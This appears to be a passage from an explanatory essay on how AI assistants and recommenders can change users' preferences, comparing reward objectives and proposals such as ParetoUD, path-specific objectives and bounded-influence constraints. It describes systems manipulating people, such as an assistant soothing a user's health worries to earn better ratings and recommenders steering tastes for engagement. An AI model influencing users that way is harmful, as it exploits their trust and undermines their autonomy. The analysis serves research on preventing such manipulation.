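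The difficulty lies in choosing how to score a whole history of events and states of mind, not in the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has made this choice, she can turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the system keeps a record of everything that has happened and receives the chosen score at the end. The proof gives her no way to choose the score. Including the person's state of mind in the description of the situation doesn't help either, because the designer must still decide which state of mind to use when scoring each step.

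Comparing scores doesn't settle the question either, because Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, and Diana, the reluctant exerciser, have identical ones. One could object that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether the content is true. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could separate the two cases, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice. Even so, the objection seems a good reason to look at how a change came about as well as at the scores before and after it.

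### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might use. ParetoUD, the last one, stands for "Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable".

| Objective | Whose scores count | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as she is then | Any change that leads to higher scores later | Favours making her easier to please |
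| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Anything she approves of in hindsight | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Whatever she wanted then | Can lock her in, or push her into a life she hates |
| Natural-shift reward | The person's as she would have become without the system | Following changes that would have happened anyway | Gives no credit for improving on those changes, and can still favour harmful influence |
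| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step | Serving her without altering how she changes | Rules out teaching and therapy that change her |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Whatever pleases her immediately | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer trusts | Whatever that version of her would want | Someone must choose the version, and serving it may change her into another |
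| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach | Only what no version of her finds worse than inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |

The next table shows the best policies under seven of these objectives for Bob, Diana, and Derek, the man who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. Where several policies tied under an objective, Carroll and colleagues listed the least desirable one.

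| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Influence | Leave alone | Nudge |
| Final reward | Influence | Encourage until the last step | Nudge |
| Initial reward | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift reward | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
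| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect both Bob and Derek from unwanted influence, and they do so by having the system influence no one. Final reward produces the strangest plan. The assistant keeps Derek writing poetry until the last moment, even though he dislikes it. When it stops, his old ambition returns and he looks back on the poetry with approval.

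Privileged reward is missing from the table because its recommendations depend on which version of each person the designer trusts. She could get every case right by trusting the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories, the Derek who knows what a poet's life is like and the Diana who has some energy, but she would be using her own moral judgement each time. Some philosophers have tried to describe a trustworthy version in general terms. Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" knows everything and is impartial, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can put Alice into such a state to find out what she would want for dinner.

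### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial reward may give the system a reason to prevent a person from changing, although it looks like the safest of the eight. It counts only what she wanted at the start, so the system seems to gain nothing by changing her. In the soup-making game described earlier, a player who cares only about fetching plates comes to like carrying onions by doing it. A robot that maximises her initial preferences would therefore have a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would help the team's score.

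Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In their more serious example, a man endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question. Asking him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because the chatbot's influence may be why he still approves of it. Similarly, an assistant that served only worried Alice would keep refusing her burgers after her doctor had told her she could eat them.

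A system that counts only a person's initial preferences can also change that person. For example, an assistant that serves Derek's ambition to be a poet motivates him to become one. It keeps encouraging him after he finds that he dislikes the life, because it counts only the preferences he had before he tried it.

The same thing happens in an admittedly implausible example. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. His original self scores this at 0, up from −1, but his new, anxious self scores it at −5.

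Derek's ambition still deserves some weight. Plenty of people would rather try to be a poet and be unhappy than never try, and an assistant that refused to help because he might not enjoy it would be patronising. But it seems wrong to keep encouraging him after he has tried the life and wants to stop. An assistant can avoid that only by giving some weight to his new view.

### Giving every version of a person a veto

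ParetoUD avoids choosing between versions of a person by requiring them to agree. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that she can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career they took, but in either career would think that staying stuck would have been worse. This rule therefore allows an assistant to push Taylor toward either one.

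Alice's versions agree about much less. In the table of invented scores, contented Alice vetoes refusing the orders, and worried Alice vetoes soothing her. The assistant is still allowed to suggest a tastier healthy dinner, but if contented Alice scored that at −1 instead of +1, the assistant couldn't do anything. Diana's trainer already can't do anything, because the tired Diana doesn't want nudges.

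The word "reachable" makes the standard even stricter, because it covers every state of mind that some policy could bring about, including those the system could produce only by manipulating someone. If a persuasive enough assistant could turn Alice into a person who loathed vegetables, that possible Alice could also veto a dinner. A system is therefore allowed to do less for people when it has more ways of changing them. It is odd to protect worried Alice's interests by consulting a version of her who would exist only if the assistant had wronged her, though some caution about persuasive systems is reasonable.

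The standard also depends on what counts as inaction. A trainer can keep quiet, but a video service has to put something on the homepage, so someone has to decide which homepage counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should reconsider whether to build the system if no useful policy meets the standard. Kanwal and Tran think that following the standard would often mean inaction in real situations, and conclude that designers can't avoid deciding which changes are good.

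### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that studying causes alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because a recommender may cause a change that the user wanted. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Another person may enjoy a film and wish he didn't. People also have preferences about how they change, and may welcome a cookery course but not a hidden campaign to change their tastes.

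They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent before showing it, a little as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it infers that someone likes 1970s musicals and she says she doesn't, it can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly. The service in the chess example could have told its viewer in spring that half her homepage was now chess and asked if she wanted that.

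However, consent requires a reliable forecast. In the earlier simulation of easy and difficult tastes, the learned model estimated that the most manipulative recommender was helping users when it was harming them. Asking for consent one video at a time wouldn't solve this, since each video has almost no effect and a viewer could agree to a thousand without considering their combined effect. The service would have to ask about the whole direction of her viewing, which is harder to predict.

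The system might also change the meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and say that nobody knows how easy it would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness could change both. The economist David George has argued that people can still judge their changing tastes as long as their higher-level preferences don't change along with them. Alice's higher-level preference has changed along with her taste, so she now wants fast food and no longer wishes that she didn't.

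Even a stable meta-preference may not deserve priority over the preference it concerns. A gay man raised to be ashamed of his sexuality may wish he weren't attracted to men. A system that simply followed this wish would try to change his desires, when many of us would say the shame is the problem. Nussbaum's and Khader's questions about the conditions in which people form their preferences apply to meta-preferences too.

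### Removing the reward for changing people

A different proposal leaves people's preferences alone and changes what the system is rewarded for. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) aims to remove the reward for user tampering, in which a recommendation leads to more clicks later by changing what the user likes. It treats the user's preferences as a "delicate" part of the world, which the system should not use as a means to an end. Training counts the clicks a recommendation gets because the user already likes it, and leaves out those it gains by changing the user's preferences. This requires an estimate of how the user would have responded if those preferences had developed without the system's influence.

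In the earlier example of two videos, ordinary training with a long enough horizon favours the video that gives the viewer a taste for a long series. A path-specific objective instead counts how long the series would have held her if her taste had not changed. If that is six minutes a night, the video and its series total only 18 minutes over three nights. The other video holds her for ten minutes a night, or 30 in total, so training no longer favours the series.

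But a system can change people without being rewarded for it. Suppose fast chess would hold the viewer for eleven minutes a night even if her taste didn't change. The system will now choose chess, and if watching it turns her into a chess fan, she changes just as much as if the system had planned it. The same problem arises in Lankireddy and colleagues' model of feedback, in which tastes drift although nothing favours the drift.

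Carroll and colleagues explain that the proposal assumes such side effects are usually less harmful than changes the system has an incentive to produce. Farquhar and colleagues formalise this assumption as "stability", but their own simulated recommender suggests that it fails in many real settings. It is still plausible for some kinds of harm, because accidents can push people in any direction, whereas a system with an incentive to change people keeps searching for ways that work.

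Ashton and Franklin object that the method also ignores welcome changes. The recommender would not deliberately help the man who wants to like mushrooms, because it could get no reward for his new taste. That may be acceptable on a video service, but it would defeat the purpose of a tutor.

### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose *Constructive Alignment*. They regard some influence as unavoidable, so they would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. The following table applies their five suggested constraints to the assistant that soothes Alice.

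| Constraint | What it requires | Does soothing Alice pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between her wants, goals, commitments and values | Yes, if she has stopped caring much about her health |
| Reflective endorsement | Her approval of what happened, judged from her final state of mind | Yes |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to a baseline | It depends on the limit and the baseline |
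| Epistemic integrity | Factual beliefs that become no less accurate | No, if the assistant plays down real risks |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping her options open when her wishes are unclear | Probably not, if poor health would limit her later |

Requiring inner coherence and reflective endorsement doesn't protect Alice, because the assistant has removed both her inner conflict and her objection. Requiring epistemic integrity is more helpful, and it also distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, since his new preference depends on false beliefs and hers needn't. But an assistant could soothe Alice without telling her anything false, by changing the subject whenever she mentioned her health.

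Much then depends on bounded influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance between her expected preferences at time t with the system and her expected preferences at that time under the baseline. The constraint sets two limits:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Suppose, for example, that 0 means a taste only for history and 1 a taste only for chess, and that a viewer would stay at 0.2 without the system. A recommender that moves her to 0.3 for 100 days uses up 100 × 0.1 = 10 units of the budget B. One that moves her to 0.7 for ten days and then lets her return to 0.2 uses up 10 × 0.5 = 5. A small lasting change therefore counts as more serious under this total than a large brief one, which seems reasonable if the brief one does no permanent damage.

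Kanwal and Tran introduce the second limit as a limit on the speed of change, but it restricts how far she may be from the baseline, not how quickly she gets there. With δ at 0.1, the system could move her from 0.2 to 0.3 overnight. The formula also compares averages. A policy with an even chance of leaving her at 0 or at 0.4 averages 0.2, so the measured influence is zero even though she is certain to change. A designer could fix both problems by limiting the change from one step to the next and comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

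Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. They also warn that a baseline without intervention is a bad guide when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They present the five constraints as one possible set, and leave to later research where to set the limits and how to measure most of the constrained quantities. Designers who use the framework have to state their value judgements, but engineers can't yet use it to decide which version of a feed to release.

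### Dropping satisfaction as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) questions whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. It argues that people build their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what matching a person's preferences means when those preferences change or conflict. It proposes that a system should instead meet standards suited to its social role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should behave as a good assistant would, by standards that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated.

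This settles part of Alice's case. Whichever Alice is right, a good human assistant wouldn't talk an employer out of worrying about her health to get a better review. It is less clear what the assistant should do when she asks for a burger. A waiter should bring it and a dietitian should probably remind her of her plans, but a general-purpose assistant has some of both roles. A sensible rule might be to remind her of her earlier request and let her cancel that request after a day's delay. This would partly respect both requests, though Alice asked for more when she was worried.

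If the standard is something other than the user's satisfaction, her approval also no longer counts as success when the system has altered it. Someone else can judge whether the assistant behaved properly. But outside judges know less about her, and in Williams and colleagues' experiments, a filter that applied written principles still let subtle manipulation through. Companies that earn money from the system would also take part in the negotiation, usually with more information and more lawyers than its users, so a standard that appears neutral could end up permitting whatever those companies already do.

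Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. The point seems right but limited, because a friend who helps Alice knows her well and can change course when she sees that something is wrong. The friend also isn't scored on whether Alice feels good about a burger, as a system optimised for satisfaction would be.

### Teachers, friends and art

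A music teacher who gets a bored teenager to love Bach has changed his preferences. He didn't ask for this, and he is glad of it afterwards partly because his tastes have changed. Anyone who proposes a rule against systems changing people's tastes ought to explain why it wouldn't also forbid her teaching. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies have long treated some shaping of preferences as a duty, from Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire to modern campaigns against smoking.

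One difference is whether the person gave permission. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as deliberately changing someone's preferences without her permission, and they think it can happen even when she knows how it works. An adult who signs up for piano lessons has given permission, and so, in a loose sense, has the reader of a novel, even if she doesn't notice the techniques that make her sympathise with a murderer. But people don't mind when a friend changes their taste in music by playing her favourite records in the car, even though she never asked permission.

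It matters more what would make the influence stop or change direction. The teacher wants her pupil to hear something in the music, and if he only pretended to like it, she would think she had failed. A recommender that maximises minutes does equally well whether he spends them on Bach or celebrity gossip. If gossip kept him listening a few minutes longer, the recommender would tend to steer him toward it, whereas the teacher would have no reason to. A teacher whose pay depended on keeping pupils enrolled might choose only easy tunes, and we would trust her influence less because it too would be aimed at keeping them.

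An influence's reach and the competition it faces also matter. The pupil hears other music from his friends and can tell his teacher that he finds Bach dull. A service that fills most of his listening time can crowd out those influences, and it adjusts to his resistance more quickly than a teacher could. Even so, a recommendation can be as unobjectionable as a good friend's if it introduces him to a composer he had never heard of and leaves him free to stop listening.

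The remaining option is to count what a person endorses afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own later judgement. As Carroll and colleagues explain, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement. He suggests a stronger test, in which she must approve both before and after. Alice's case meets only Paul and Sunstein's test, because she approves afterwards but did not approve beforehand.

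The stronger test does not necessarily rule out the music teacher, even though her pupil thought beforehand that Bach was boring. Pettigrew asks for a person's overall judgement, which can give weight to what they will value at other times, so the pupil could find Bach boring and still agree that it would be nice to enjoy him. Worried Alice could not agree that it would be nice to enjoy fast food without guilt, because that was the change she wanted to prevent.

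Often nobody asked the person beforehand whether she wanted the change, so we have only her endorsement afterwards. That endorsement still has some value if she maintains it after learning how the preference arose. Someone could tell Alice that the assistant soothed her because soothed users give higher ratings, and see whether she remains content. The philosopher John Christman has proposed a related test of autonomy, which is whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire if she had paid attention to the process. A thorough enough influence could also change how Alice reacts to the explanation, so it would be better to ask her after a few months away from the assistant.

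An experiment could test how far such endorsements can be trusted. A video service would recruit volunteers who agreed to let it influence their tastes, then randomly steer half toward chess and half toward history. Later it would ask everyone whether they were glad of the change. If 90% of each group said yes, their answers would give no reason to prefer one change to the other, although both might have been good for people. If 90% of the history group and 50% of the chess group said yes, that would be some evidence that the move toward history suited people better. The experimenters should also measure things the steering wasn't meant to affect, such as sleep and time with friends. In Alice's case, a doctor could check whether the worries the assistant soothed were justified.
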